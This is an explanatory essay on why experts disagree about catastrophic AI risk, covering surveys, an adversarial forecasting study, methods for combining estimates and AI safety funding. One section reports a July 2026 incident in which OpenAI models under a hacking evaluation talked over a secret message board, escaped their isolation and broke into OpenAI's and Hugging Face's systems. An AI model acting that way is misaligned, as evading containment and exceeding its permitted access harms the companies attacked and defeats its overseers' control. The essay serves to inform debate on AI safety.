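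The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor named another view, that AI is a "normal technology". Texas Public Radio's *The AI safety debate is confusing* describes its supporters as rejecting both utopian and dystopian accounts of AI. On this view, the harms come mainly from what people do with AI. One of Field's respondents said that the most pressing risk was "evil corporations using AI in unethical ways". If so, rules on particular uses matter more than research on controlling future systems. But AI can also cause harm that no user intended, as when OpenAI's agents hacked other companies in July 2026. A supporter could answer that better engineering would have contained the agents, as it contains failures in other industries. The incident therefore weakens the view without refuting it.

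Timnit Gebru, who formerly co-led Google's Ethical AI team, is a leading figure among the AI ethics researchers who prioritise present harms, including mass surveillance and the exploitation of workers. Some of them say that talk of a future superintelligence distracts from those harms. LeCun's worry about centralised control is related, since rules meant to prevent catastrophe could favour large firms if smaller ones can't afford to comply.

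People who worry about catastrophe often worry about concentrated power too. It was among the concerns raised most often in Field and colleagues' interviews with researchers, and almost all of those researchers favoured making companies more transparent, which would help with both problems. Some research also serves both purposes. A tool that reveals why a model rejected a job applicant might also reveal that a model is deceiving the people who test it. The charge that one kind of work distracts from the other is strongest when they compete for the same money or the same legislators' time.

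Some criticism of safety work comes from people who want more of it. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, has urged researchers to avoid safety projects that mainly make systems more capable. Suppose a new training method halves the chance that a model misbehaves on any given task, but makes the model so useful that companies give it three times as many tasks. The number of incidents then rises by half. Defenders of this work usually reply that companies would have developed the useful methods anyway, and that better tests or monitoring add little to what a model can do. The objection is a good reason to choose safety projects carefully, but not to abandon them.

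The opposite objection is that safety research can't succeed in time, so development should stop. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's warning about superintelligence fits this view, and Roman Yampolskiy puts the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe at 99%, according to Field. Texas Public Radio reports that Senator Bernie Sanders wants a permanent ban on superintelligence, a treaty with China, and an immediate pause until scientists have established clear safety rules.

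The best reply is that safeguards may not have to be perfect. If systems fail visibly while they are still too weak to do irreparable damage, developers can learn by trial and error, as engineers usually do. This won't work if the first serious failure does irreparable damage, or if companies ignore the warnings. A halt to AI development would also need some safety research, to check that nobody was cheating and to decide when it was safe to resume.

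### Have the sceptics simply not met the arguments?

Field wanted to learn which of these beliefs go together and whether sceptics know the safety literature. He emailed 1,090 people, and 111 (about 10%) responded. Most of those he invited had published at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. He also wrote to about 100 doctoral students, about 20 LinkedIn contacts, and safety researchers from the Cambridge fellowship programme that funded his work. About two-thirds of the respondents were academics, 16% worked in industry and 9% in AI safety.

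The table shows how many agreed with seven of his nine statements, and each group's average answer on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Field defined AGI (artificial general intelligence) as AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists.

| Statement | Agreed | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |
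| Advanced AI will develop drives for self-preservation | 51% | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
| Catastrophic risks are overstated | 43% | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| AGI is too far away to worry about | 42% | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals | 37% | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 35% | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Safety work often slows progress and wastes time | 17% | 2.14 | 2.29 | 1.86 |

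If the same people answered both questions, at least a fifth of respondents said both that researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks and that people overstate them, since 77% and 43% add up to 120%. These views are compatible. A structural engineer might think that newspapers exaggerate the danger of collapsing bridges and still expect her colleagues to worry about it. Few respondents in any group thought safety work was a waste of time.

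Field found that the answers formed two clusters. People who saw AI as a "controllable tool" tended to think it would have no goals of its own, that people could switch it off, and that others overstated the catastrophic risks. They also wanted AGI sooner. People who saw AI as an "uncontrollable agent" expected drives for self-preservation to emerge and thought researchers should be concerned. The clusters are tendencies, and many respondents mixed the two views. Field linked two beliefs whenever their correlation reached 0.25, a level at which one belief accounts for only about 6% of the variation in the other.

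Respondents who knew the safety literature were less likely to hold the "tool" view. Field asked how well they knew scalable oversight, meaning methods for supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors. Among those who knew the idea fairly well, 15% agreed that we can always turn AI off, compared with 41% of the rest. Most respondents knew little about such ideas, and 63% had at most heard of instrumental convergence. Field suggests that some scepticism comes more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with its premises.

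The link does not show that learning about safety makes people worried, because worry may come first. Someone who already fears AI has a reason to read about safety and perhaps to work on it. The way Field recruited people could also produce the link by itself. Suppose a survey reaches 100 researchers, and learning a certain technical term changed none of their minds. Ten of them work on safety, and all ten know the term and are worried. Among the other 90, a third are worried and a fifth know the term, with no connection between the two. Then 16 of the 28 people who know the term are worried (57%), compared with 24 of the 72 who don't (33%).

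Field's safety researchers were unusual, and every average he reports for them is a multiple of one-seventh, which suggests that only seven of them answered these questions. The same reasoning from correlation would also support the opposite conclusion. The most concerned respondents knew slightly less about mainstream machine learning, so a sceptic could say that they worry because they don't understand how the systems work.

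Field directly tested whether learning changes people's views. He randomly assigned respondents one of four short readings and asked for their views before and after. Three were warnings by the AI researcher Stuart Russell, the computer scientist Bill Joy and the former OpenAI employee Leopold Aschenbrenner. The fourth, for comparison, was a magazine article about AI that did not mention AGI or existential risk. Concern rose slightly, but the change was too small to distinguish from chance. The study could easily have missed a real effect, because only 87 people got past the reading, about 22 for each text. A few minutes with an excerpt is also a weak form of education.

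### Eight weeks of argument

The Forecasting Research Institute gave people far longer to persuade one another. In April and May 2023 it ran an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree and what evidence would bring them closer. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues give the full results in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* and later published *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* in the journal *Risk Analysis* (2025).

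The institute recruited 11 sceptics and 11 worried participants. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting world events, usually a year or two ahead. The worried participants were safety researchers and other people who knew the subject well. Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median worried participant spent 31. Participants read, argued on an online forum, and joined a call every two weeks where they had to summarise an opponent's view.

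A worried group and a sceptical group forecast whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The definition covered only human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years, so a permanent loss of control that left most people alive would not count. The worried group's median estimate fell from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' median rose from 0.1% to 0.12%.

The debate contributed little even to this slight convergence. Six worried participants lowered their estimates, and three of them attributed this to how governments and the public had responded to AI that spring. Five sceptics raised their estimates, not counting the correction of a typing error, while four lowered theirs, and the sceptics' mean estimate fell from 0.54% to 0.46%.

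The participants understood one another fairly well. When the team asked both groups for the best arguments on each side, the two groups' lists closely matched. This is better evidence than Field's that unfamiliarity is not the main cause of disagreement, at least among people like these. But there were only 22 participants, and the institute had chosen them because they disagreed strongly. People with less settled views might have changed their minds more.

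The two groups disagreed less on some questions than in their headline forecasts. Both thought AI had about a 90% chance of outperforming humans in more than 95% of economically important kinds of cognitive work by 2100. For a wider set of very bad outcomes over the next thousand years, including a large fall in population or wellbeing, the sceptics' median forecast was 30% and the worried group's was 40%. But the worried group expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, while the sceptics expected this by 2450.

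They also differed over whether survival or catastrophe was the normal course of events, and so which one needed explaining. Sceptics argued that many things would have to go wrong for humanity to die out. If a catastrophe requires six separate failures, each with a 30% chance once the previous ones have happened, its probability is about 0.07% (0.3⁶). One worried participant replied that survival also requires many things to go right. If it depends on six successes, each with a 95% chance, humanity has about a 74% chance of surviving and a 26% chance of catastrophe. Both calculations are correct, and although the numbers are invented, they are close to the two groups' actual estimates.

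Vox describes the disagreement as a dispute over the burden of proof. The sceptics started from the observations that the world usually changes slowly and that humans have survived for hundreds of thousands of years. The worried group started from what happened to other species when a more intelligent one arrived. They were also more willing to trust a theoretical argument with several steps, while the sceptics wanted to see examples. More facts about current AI systems do not easily settle this kind of difference.

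### What each side said would change its mind

The participants helped devise questions about events that could happen by 2030, and estimated the chance of catastrophe if each event happened. The table gives the median answers for some of the events that mattered most. For comparison, the sceptics initially put the chance of catastrophe at 0.1% and the worried group put it at 25%.

| If this happens by 2030 | Worried group | Sceptics |
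|---|---|---|
| The median superforecaster puts the risk of extinction at 5% or more | 28% | 1% |
| Testers find that AI can copy itself, gain resources and evade shutdown | 25% | 1% |
| AI deliberately changes or heavily influences a democratic election | 20% | 1% |
| At least two major powers are at war for a year | 40% | 0.2% |
| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their estimates | 6% | 0.1% |
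| Experts accept a theoretical solution to alignment | 2% | 0.1% |

The sceptics would respond to demonstrations of danger, and the worried group mostly to progress in alignment. A breakthrough in alignment would therefore reassure the worried group without affecting the sceptics, who were hardly worried to begin with. (Both groups gave such a breakthrough a 5% chance by 2030, which lends some support to people who say that safety research will not succeed in time.)

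One of the best questions for bringing the groups together was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find such abilities in the most advanced models. Finding them would alarm the sceptics, and not finding them would slightly reassure the worried group. On average, though, Rosenberg and colleagues expected the answer to narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents only from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5.

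Part of the reason is that anyone who is very confident must think that contrary evidence is unlikely to appear. Someone who puts the risk at 0.1%, for example, can consistently think there is at most a 10% chance that she will soon put it at 1%. A 20% chance would by itself contribute 0.2% (20% of 1%) to her estimate, which is double her total.

Among the events due by 2030, each group also thought it would learn most from seeing people like themselves change their minds. The sceptics chose superforecasters, and the worried group chose alignment researchers. Rosenberg and colleagues think participants would probably take such a change as a sign of important new evidence, though they might instead be deferring to friends and colleagues. But if everyone waits for their own side to move, opinion may change slowly even when the evidence changes quickly.

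### Has later evidence changed minds?

One way to decide whom to believe is to see who has predicted AI better so far. In 2022, before the adversarial collaboration, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a larger forecasting tournament with 169 people. Its *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* compared forecasts with events on 38 questions that had an answer by mid-2025, and found that superforecasters and subject experts had performed about equally well overall. Both groups underestimated AI's progress in mathematics. The superforecasters expected an AI to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035 and the experts in 2030, but according to Field and colleagues it happened in 2025. Neither group's record is good enough to justify taking its forecasts for 2100 on trust.

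The breach of Hugging Face was closer to the kind of evidence that sceptics had asked for. Hugging Face runs a platform where developers share AI models and data. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing several models' hacking skills, with some of their usual safeguards reduced, in an environment meant to isolate them from the internet. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the models communicated through unauthorised channels, got around the isolation, and compromised parts of both OpenAI's research infrastructure and Hugging Face's systems. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that the agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages on a secret message board while trying to do well on the test.

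People who see AI as a tool and people who see it as an agent can both find support in this incident. OpenAI said that its models had no malicious intent and were only trying to solve the evaluation (Fortune, 2026). A Hugging Face employee who helped investigate said that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". This sounds like badly contained software to someone with the "tool" view, while someone who believes in instrumental convergence sees what the theory predicts, because agents with a harmless goal did harmful things that seemed useful. According to CyberScoop's *OpenAI*, a news report on the company's technical findings, the behaviour had emerged more than two months earlier. The same report states that OpenAI judged the breach to be as much a failure of alignment as of security, which doesn't fit either view perfectly.

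The breach does not clearly satisfy the test the forecasters set in 2023. They asked whether evaluators would conclude that AI could copy itself, gain resources and evade attempts to shut it down outside a controlled environment. Escaping isolation and breaking into a company is a step towards that, but it does not show all three abilities. The sceptics also said they would become much more worried if AI killed people in two separate incidents, the second worse than the first, and nothing like that happened here.

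Prominent sceptics have shown little public sign of changing their views. Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist, argued in a 2023 essay that fears of existential risk were overblown. In September 2026 Texas Public Radio still placed him among those who want AI to advance without the burden of regulation. By then Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, had become one of the industry's leading opponents of a slowdown. LeCun's remarks in TVW's coverage after the breach match his earlier view, but they are undated and may predate it. None of the three is known to have reversed his position, but only a few months have passed, and public figures may be slow to admit doubts.

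People who were already worried reacted more strongly. One of the breach's outside investigators wrote on the blog Planned Obsolescence that parts of it had surprised her, and called it "a major warning shot". Dario Amodei and other heads of AI companies called for slower development that September, though Amodei had already spoken of an existential danger years before. The summer's events seem to have changed sceptics' beliefs less than they changed what already worried people were willing to do.

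This is roughly what we should expect even if everyone reasoned well. Suppose a sceptic puts the risk of an AI catastrophe at 0.1% and a worried researcher puts it at 20%. If both think an incident like this is three times as likely if AI will cause a catastrophe as if it won't, each should triple their odds. The sceptic moves to about 0.3% and the researcher to about 43%. Both gave the evidence the same weight, but the gap between them grew from about 20 percentage points to about 43.

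### Do people believe what pays them?

Financial interest is an obvious possible reason for some of the scepticism. Huang sells the chips that AI companies depend on. Andreessen, his fellow investor Ben Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, founded Leading the Future, a political fund that supports candidates who favour AI and campaigns against those who advocate regulation. All four could lose money if governments restricted AI development.

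People who worry about AI have interests at stake too. Many safety researchers depend on grants from a few donors who share their concern. Holden Karnofsky, who founded one of the largest of these donors, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), now works at Anthropic and is married to its co-founder Daniela Amodei. Companies may also gain from warning that their products could threaten humanity, because the warnings make the products sound powerful and therefore worth investing in. Such interests may be one reason researchers at frontier developers take explosive growth more seriously than academics do, although these researchers also know more about the latest models.

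Self-interest is a poor explanation, however, for views that harm or don't benefit the people who hold them. Geoffrey Hinton gave up a job at Google, Jacob Coxon gave up one at Anthropic, and both warned the public about the danger. On the other side, Gebru left Google after a dispute over a paper on the problems of language models, so loyalty to the industry is an unlikely reason for her emphasis on present harms. The superforecasters in the adversarial collaboration received an hourly wage and had no obvious stake in AI, yet they gave some of the lowest estimates. In Field's survey, respondents from industry were the most likely to call catastrophic risks overstated but the least likely to call safety work a waste of time, though his table suggests there were only about 14 of them.

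Money probably influences who campaigns, how loudly, and for which policies more than it influences what people privately believe. It also affects research on the disagreement itself. Open Philanthropy paid for the adversarial collaboration and suggested some of the worried participants, and a fellowship for AI safety researchers paid for Field's survey. Both funders might have liked to hear that sceptics change their minds once they have read the arguments. But Field reported no clear effect from his readings, and Rosenberg and colleagues reported that 80 hours had moved the median sceptic by 0.02 percentage points.

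## Does expert disagreement weaken the case for safety work?

Eight weeks of debate barely changed either side's views in the Forecasting Research Institute's study, so donors and officials who must decide about AI safety work now will do so while experts still disagree. Worked examples can show much of what they should conclude from the disagreement, but finding out whether it actually changes what they do requires separate causal evidence.

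The case for safety work does not depend on experts agreeing. Their disagreement about a risk does not rule it out, and waiting until they agree carries its own risk.

### Combining two estimates

Suppose one group of experts puts the risk of an AI catastrophe at 10%, an equally credible group puts it at 0.1%, and an official with no view of her own needs a single figure. The obvious method is to average the two estimates, which gives 5.05%.

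Many forecasters prefer to average the odds, the ratio of the chance that something happens to the chance that it doesn't. The odds are 1 to 9 for a 10% risk and 1 to 999 for a 0.1% risk. Their geometric mean, the square root of their product, is about 1 to 95, a probability of 1.04%.

Suppose a safety programme would remove one hundredth of the risk. The official would estimate that it lowers the chance of catastrophe by about 1 in 2,000 if she uses the simple average, and by about 1 in 9,600 if she averages the odds. Her choice of method changes the estimated benefit almost fivefold, even though the evidence about AI is the same.

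The simple average makes sense if one group is right and she cannot tell which. An online essay, *Average probabilities, not log odds*, defends it partly because one overconfident source can't distort it much. If the sceptics had said one in a billion instead of 0.1%, the simple average would still be about 5%, but the average of the odds would fall to about 1 in 95,000. Averaging odds can also give incoherent answers. Suppose three experts each give a different runner in a three-runner race a 50% chance and the other two 25% each. The averaged odds give each runner about 32.5%, which adds up to about 97% even though one of them must win.

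On the other hand, an extreme figure sometimes reflects real knowledge. A commenter on the essay imagined nine people who put the chance of winning a lottery at 1 in 100 million and a tenth who puts it at 1 in 10. The simple average is about 1 in 100, which makes the ticket look like a bargain. Another commenter pointed out that on Metaculus, a forecasting website, averaged odds have consistently beaten averaged probabilities on yes-or-no questions. But nobody can calculate the sceptics' 0.1% from known rules, as they could a lottery's odds. This is a reason to lean towards the simple average for AI, though not a decisive one.

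Neither method brings the estimate down to the sceptics' 0.1%. To accept that figure, the official would have to be almost certain that the worried group is wrong, and she has no grounds for that if the groups are equally credible. If she trusted the sceptics nine times as much, the simple average would still be 1.09%, but the average of the odds would be only 0.16%. Someone who trusts the sceptics far more and prefers to average the odds can therefore end up close to the sceptics' figure.

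A worried expert might ask why she should give any weight to people she thinks are mistaken. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* discusses a theorem by the economist Robert Aumann, which shows that two perfectly rational people can't go on disagreeing if they start from the same assumptions and each knows what the other has concluded. Real experts start from different assumptions, so the theorem doesn't imply that they should agree. It does imply that when they keep disagreeing, either their assumptions differ or someone is reasoning badly, and an outsider usually can't tell whose judgement to discount.

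Some methods of combining expert estimates give answers outside the range of those estimates. In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (2026), Andrew Lohn of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology describes a rule that treats each expert as a separate source of evidence. If two experts put the risk of catastrophe at 15% and 20%, and neither admits to any ignorance, the rule gives 4.2%, because each expert has supplied evidence that there will be no catastrophe. For estimates of 10% and 0.1%, it gives about 1 in 9,000, far below even the sceptics' figure.

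That result assumes everyone started at 50% before seeing any evidence. If they started at 0.1% instead, the sceptics have learned nothing on balance, the worried group has found strong evidence of danger, and the combined estimate is 10%. But experts on both sides have read many of the same arguments, so their views are not separate evidence. Averaging their estimates is cruder but suits the situation better.

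### Are the numbers worth combining?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who think of AI as a normal technology, would object to relying on estimates of extinction risk from AI. In their essay *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, they point out that insurers can estimate the risk of a car crash from past crashes, and astronomers can estimate the risk from large asteroids by extrapolating from thousands of small impacts. There is no comparable record for extinction caused by AI, and no accepted theory for predicting it. They conclude that the estimates are guesses, and that stating them as numbers makes them look better founded than they are.

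We also can't rely on track records to decide whose guess to trust. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine one forecaster who always knows the true probability and another who does too but never gives a figure below 1%. The second exaggerates every rare danger, sometimes enormously. But under a common scoring method, it would take about a hundred million forecasts for the first to have a 95% chance of scoring better. Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that estimates of AI risk are too high, because people who think AI will transform the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and because a high estimate has become a sign of commitment among safety researchers.

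An official who accepts this could cut the worried group's figure from, say, 10% to 1%. The simple average would then fall to 0.55% and the programme's benefit to about 1 in 18,000, which would make the case for the programme much weaker but not eliminate it. Even if she refused to use any number, she would still be making a decision, because a government that spends nothing is acting as if the risk were too small to matter.

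Narayanan and Kapoor's best argument is about legitimacy. They write that a liberal state should not limit people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. One of their examples is a restriction on releasing AI models openly, which would burden people who have good reason to doubt the danger. The argument has much less force against research grants, which restrict nobody, and governments often fund research whose results are uncertain. They also accept that forecasts may help companies and other private decision-makers, so their objection doesn't apply to private donors who use them.

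Lohn has a different remedy for unreliable probabilities. He imagines a six-sided die with only three faces visible, one marked with a star and two blank. The chance of rolling a star could be anywhere from one in six to four in six, depending on how many of the hidden faces have stars. Someone going by the visible faces might estimate it at one in three, but that single number doesn't show how much is unknown.

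An expert who puts the risk of catastrophe at 25% may have solid evidence on both sides, or almost none on either. Lohn therefore wants officials to also ask how strong the evidence is that the catastrophe will happen, and how strong the evidence is that it won't. He shows that the two groups in the Forecasting Research Institute's study could, mathematically, have agreed completely about the evidence for catastrophe and differed only about the evidence against it. If so, a funder would learn most from research into the reasons for expecting advanced AI to remain safe. But Lohn admits that answers to these questions would still be attempts to quantify what nobody knows.

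### What if the programme does harm?

People also dispute the example's assumption that the programme works. A new safety technique might make models more useful and speed up their deployment, or it might give false assurance. If the programme is equally likely to remove or add one hundredth of the risk, its expected benefit is zero, whether the risk is 10% or 0.1%.

If the possible benefit and harm are the same size, the programme helps on balance only if benefit is more likely than harm. With a 60% chance of benefit and a 40% chance of harm, the expected reduction is one five-hundredth of the risk, or about 1 in 9,900 using the simple average. If the possible harm is three times as large as the possible benefit, the chance of benefit has to exceed 75%. A high estimate of the danger doesn't help justify a doubtful programme, because it raises the estimated harm and benefit in the same proportion.

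People's views on the danger may also be linked to their views on the remedy. Many who think catastrophe is likely think so because they expect alignment to be very hard. Suppose the worried group expects the programme to remove only a thousandth of the risk, while the sceptics expect it to remove a hundredth of the little risk they see. If the official averages the two estimates of the risk, averages the two estimates of the programme's effect, and multiplies the results, she gets a benefit of 1 in 3,600, which is larger than either group's view supports. If she instead works out the benefit on each group's view and then averages, she gets about 1 in 18,000.

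About 90% of that benefit comes from the possibility that the worried group is right. The share was 99% in the original example, where both groups agreed on the programme's effect. A funder with no view on who is right should therefore mostly choose work that would still be useful if the danger were large.

### Could the money do more good elsewhere?

A programme can reduce the risk and still be a poor use of money. Suppose it costs $1 billion, a catastrophe would kill all eight billion people now alive, and another charity can save a life for $5,000. The table shows the programme's rough cost per expected life saved, excluding people not yet born.

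| Estimate of the risk | If it removes one hundredth | If it removes one thousandth |
|---|---|---|
| 10% (worried group) | $125 | $1,250 |
| 5.05% (simple average) | $250 | $2,500 |
| 1.04% (average of the odds) | $1,200 | $12,000 |
| 0.1% (sceptics) | $12,500 | $125,000 |

If the programme removes one hundredth of the risk, the choice between averages makes no difference, because the programme beats the charity on both and loses only on the sceptics' figure. If it removes one thousandth, it wins on the simple average but loses on the average of the odds, so where the money goes depends on how the opinions are combined.

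A sceptic in the Forecasting Research Institute's study, quoted by Rosenberg and colleagues, thought that a 1% chance of losing 60% of humanity called for the same policy response as a 25% chance. That is plausible when governments are deciding whether to act at all, but less so when they are deciding how much to spend or whether to choose AI safety over work on malaria.

### Tiny chances of enormous losses

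This kind of arithmetic can seem to justify too much. In a philosophical thought experiment called "Pascal's mugging", a stranger asks for someone's wallet and promises an enormous reward in return. If the reward is large enough, even a tiny chance that the stranger is honest appears to justify handing over the wallet. With the same reasoning, anyone could justify funding for a safety project by describing a terrible enough disaster.

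*Fundamental physics, existential risks and human futures* proposes safeguards for acting on a figure of this kind. People should first be confident about limits on both the probability and the size of the loss. They should also look for other dangers that would score just as highly, since money spent on one is not available for the rest.

The philosopher Huw Price thinks the objection is irrelevant to AI, because the probabilities that experts give are far from tiny. In *Big bang, low bar*, Price (2024) argues that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be before we can safely ignore it. The burden of proof therefore falls more heavily on people who want to dismiss the danger. He compares this to a criminal trial, where the prosecution bears the burden because convicting an innocent person is such a serious harm.

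Price's main example is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986. NASA's managers said they aimed for a 1 in 100,000 risk of catastrophic failure, while its engineers put the risk at about 1 in 100 per launch. NASA lost two shuttles in 135 missions, so the engineers' estimate was much closer. But *Challenger* is famous because it ended badly, and launches that engineers wrongly expected to fail get far less attention.

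Price's reply works for the programme in the example. A reduction of 1 in 9,600 is about the size of an American's annual risk of dying on the road, which governments spend heavily to reduce. The reply works less well for a small grant. A project that removes a millionth of a 1% risk has a 1 in 100 million chance of preventing the catastrophe, and its supporters probably can't tell that figure from zero. A donor can reasonably judge thousands of such grants together if she has some reason to think their combined effect would be noticeable.

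### Is disagreement itself a warning?

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who expect superintelligence to kill everyone if companies build it with current methods, think the lack of consensus should make people more worried. On the website of their book, *If Anyone Builds It*, they argue that experts in a mature technical field don't disagree this much about how their own machines work. They compare AI with the Manhattan Project, where they say practically every scientist would have agreed that thermonuclear war risked a global catastrophe. By contrast, Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun shared a Turing Award for the work behind modern AI, but Hinton and Bengio warn of the danger while LeCun dismisses it.

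Yudkowsky and Soares grant that immaturity usually makes a technology safer. While physicists were still arguing about the basic properties of matter, they were nowhere near building an atomic bomb, because building one requires understanding how it works. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that AI is different because developers "grow" increasingly capable systems through training without understanding what happens inside them. If physicists were growing ever larger bombs in the same way, and two-thirds of the most honoured scientists were begging them to stop, they argue, nobody would be reassured that the remaining third disagreed.

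The comparison with the Manhattan Project is somewhat unfair. People can easily agree that a war fought with hydrogen bombs would be dangerous, and AI researchers might agree just as readily about a war fought with AI weapons. It is harder to judge whether a machine will escape its makers' control. But the central point is sound. Developers can now build systems they don't understand, so their lack of understanding no longer guarantees that the systems are weak.

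Yudkowsky and Soares concede that disagreement does not establish their thesis, but they think it fits their view of AI as an immature field better than the opposing view that the field is mature. A sceptic can add that if nobody understands AI well, neither do the people who predict disaster, and that immature fields also produce false alarms. Physicists on the Manhattan Project, for example, worried for a time that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere, until their calculations showed that it would not.

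The field's immaturity is therefore a reason for both sides to be less confident. Someone who puts the risk at 0.1% should raise their estimate, and someone who puts it at 99% should lower theirs. Yudkowsky and Soares are close to the second position, so the argument applies to them as well as to the sceptics.

### Research that could settle the question

The fear that an atomic bomb would ignite the atmosphere went away because physicists could check it. Research on AI can likewise be worth funding even if it doesn't make any system safer, because it can show whether an expensive precaution is necessary. Economists call this benefit the value of information.

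Suppose a $10 billion precaution would halve the risk of an AI disaster that would do $1 trillion of damage. If the risk is 10%, the precaution prevents $50 billion of expected damage, a net gain of $40 billion. If the risk is 0.1%, it prevents only $0.5 billion, a net loss of $9.5 billion. A government that thinks the two figures equally likely should go ahead, because the average gain is $15.25 billion. If research could first reveal the true figure, the government would take the precaution only when the risk was high, for an average gain of $20 billion, so the research would be worth up to $4.75 billion.

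That value comes entirely from the disagreement. If one group had said 10% and the other 8%, the precaution would be worthwhile either way, and the government would gain nothing by finding out who was right.

Weak evidence may also be worth nothing. Suppose a study identifies the right figure 80% of the time. After a reassuring result, there is still a 20% chance that the risk is high, and the precaution still has an expected gain of $0.4 billion. The government would take the precaution whatever the study found, so it shouldn't pay for the study. A study that is right 90% of the time could change the decision and would be worth about $2.3 billion.

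The questions that participants devised in the Forecasting Research Institute's study were far from conclusive. But for at least half of each group, Rosenberg and colleagues found a question at least 5 to 10% as informative as knowing for certain whether AI would cause a catastrophe. Because so much money depends on the answer, even a small fraction of the value of certainty may justify paying for a good deal of testing.

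But waiting for the results can be dangerous if the disaster might come first. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) argues that governments that demand too much evidence will systematically neglect some risks. Governments can fund tests while they consider costlier measures, and doubts about the danger are a good reason to do this kind of safety work.

### When dissent helps a field

Disagreement can also improve the research. The philosopher Philip Kitcher argued in *The Division of Cognitive Labor* (1990) that a scientific community may do better if some members pursue an approach that most consider less promising. Suppose ten teams working on the favoured approach would have a 60% chance of solving a problem. If two of them switch to a different approach, the remaining eight have a 57% chance and the two have a 15% chance. If the approaches succeed or fail independently, the chance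 that at least one works is about 63%. Kitcher noted that ambition can produce this division without planning, because a scientist who succeeds with an unpopular approach shares the credit with fewer people.

If the two dissenting teams had only a 2% chance, the total would be about 58%, and the community would do better to put all ten teams on the favoured approach. Dissent wastes effort when the alternative is this unpromising. Since nobody knows the true chances in advance, a field has to tolerate some wasted effort to keep its good alternatives.

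In *The Epistemic Benefit of Transient Diversity* (2010), the philosopher Kevin Zollman studied how a field can abandon a good idea too early, using research on stomach ulcers as an example. After a large study in 1954 failed to find bacteria in patients' stomachs, most researchers gave up the theory that bacteria cause ulcers. The theory was correct, but it did not regain support until the 1980s.

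As a simplified example, suppose a new treatment cures 60% of patients and the old one cures 50%. In a trial of ten patients, the new treatment has about a one in six chance of curing four or fewer and looking worse. If five clinics all rely on the same trial, they have that same chance of all dropping the better treatment, and nobody then collects the evidence that would correct the mistake. If each clinic runs its own trial and ignores the others, the chance that all five drop it is about 1 in 8,000.

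In Zollman's simulations, researchers who saw fewer of one another's results took longer to agree but were more likely to settle on the better option. Strong initial opinions had a similar benefit. But researchers with both strong opinions and little contact could go on disagreeing long after the evidence should have settled the matter. Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor's *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (2017) later showed that limited contact helps mainly when the better option is hard to identify. That is probably the case in alignment, since researchers can't yet test their methods on the systems that worry them most.

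These benefits depend on the dissenters doing research. An alignment researcher who distrusts the popular methods and tries another one improves the field's chances of success. So does a sceptic who designs an experiment to show that a reported danger is an artefact of the test. A sceptic who thinks the whole subject is a mistake and works on something else produces no alternative method and no evidence that could change anyone's mind.

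## Does disagreement reduce the money and people available?

Sceptics who ignore AI safety could still harm it if their doubts discourage donors and recruits. Spending on safety has grown fast while experts continued to disagree, so doubt has not stopped funding from growing overall. It can still block particular projects, and it may keep some people out of the field.

### How much money there is

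Coefficient Giving, the largest donor, committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding (training and recruiting people) in 2024 and $351 million in 2025. It expected to commit more than $1 billion in 2026, according to its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026). Some of these grants cover two or three years of work, so when commitments are growing, they exceed what grantees spend that year.

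Manifund, an online grants platform, also tracks the other donors. The table summarizes the estimates in its *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), as of 1 November.

| Funder | 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409M | $1,000M |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250M |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60M | $200M |
| Macroscopic | $30M | $100M |
| Astralis Foundation | no figure | $100M |
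| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35M | $64M |
| Seven smaller funders | about $32M | about $138M |

These add up to about $570 million in 2025 and $1.85 billion in 2026, but the 2026 total is uncertain. Longview has taken down the page with its $200 million target, the OpenAI Foundation has not published a list of its safety grants, and Macroscopic's figure includes its other causes, such as animal welfare. Some money is counted twice because funders give to one another. Manifund's 2025 figure for Coefficient Giving also differs from Coefficient Giving's own, because Manifund added up two public lists of grants, one of which also covers other catastrophic risks. The growth is too large for these problems to explain.

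Governments spend much less. The UK's AI Security Institute, which studies and tests advanced AI, has a budget of £66 million for 2025/26 and £60 million for each year from then to 2029/30, according to DSIT, the British science ministry. Congress gave its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), $10 million for fiscal 2026, according to *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026). IFP, a Washington think tank, puts CAISI's actual funding at about $15 million, including part of a government loan, and estimates that even a minimal version of the centre needs $26 million a year. In August 2026 alone, Coefficient Giving committed $352 million, about 35 times what Congress gave CAISI for the year.

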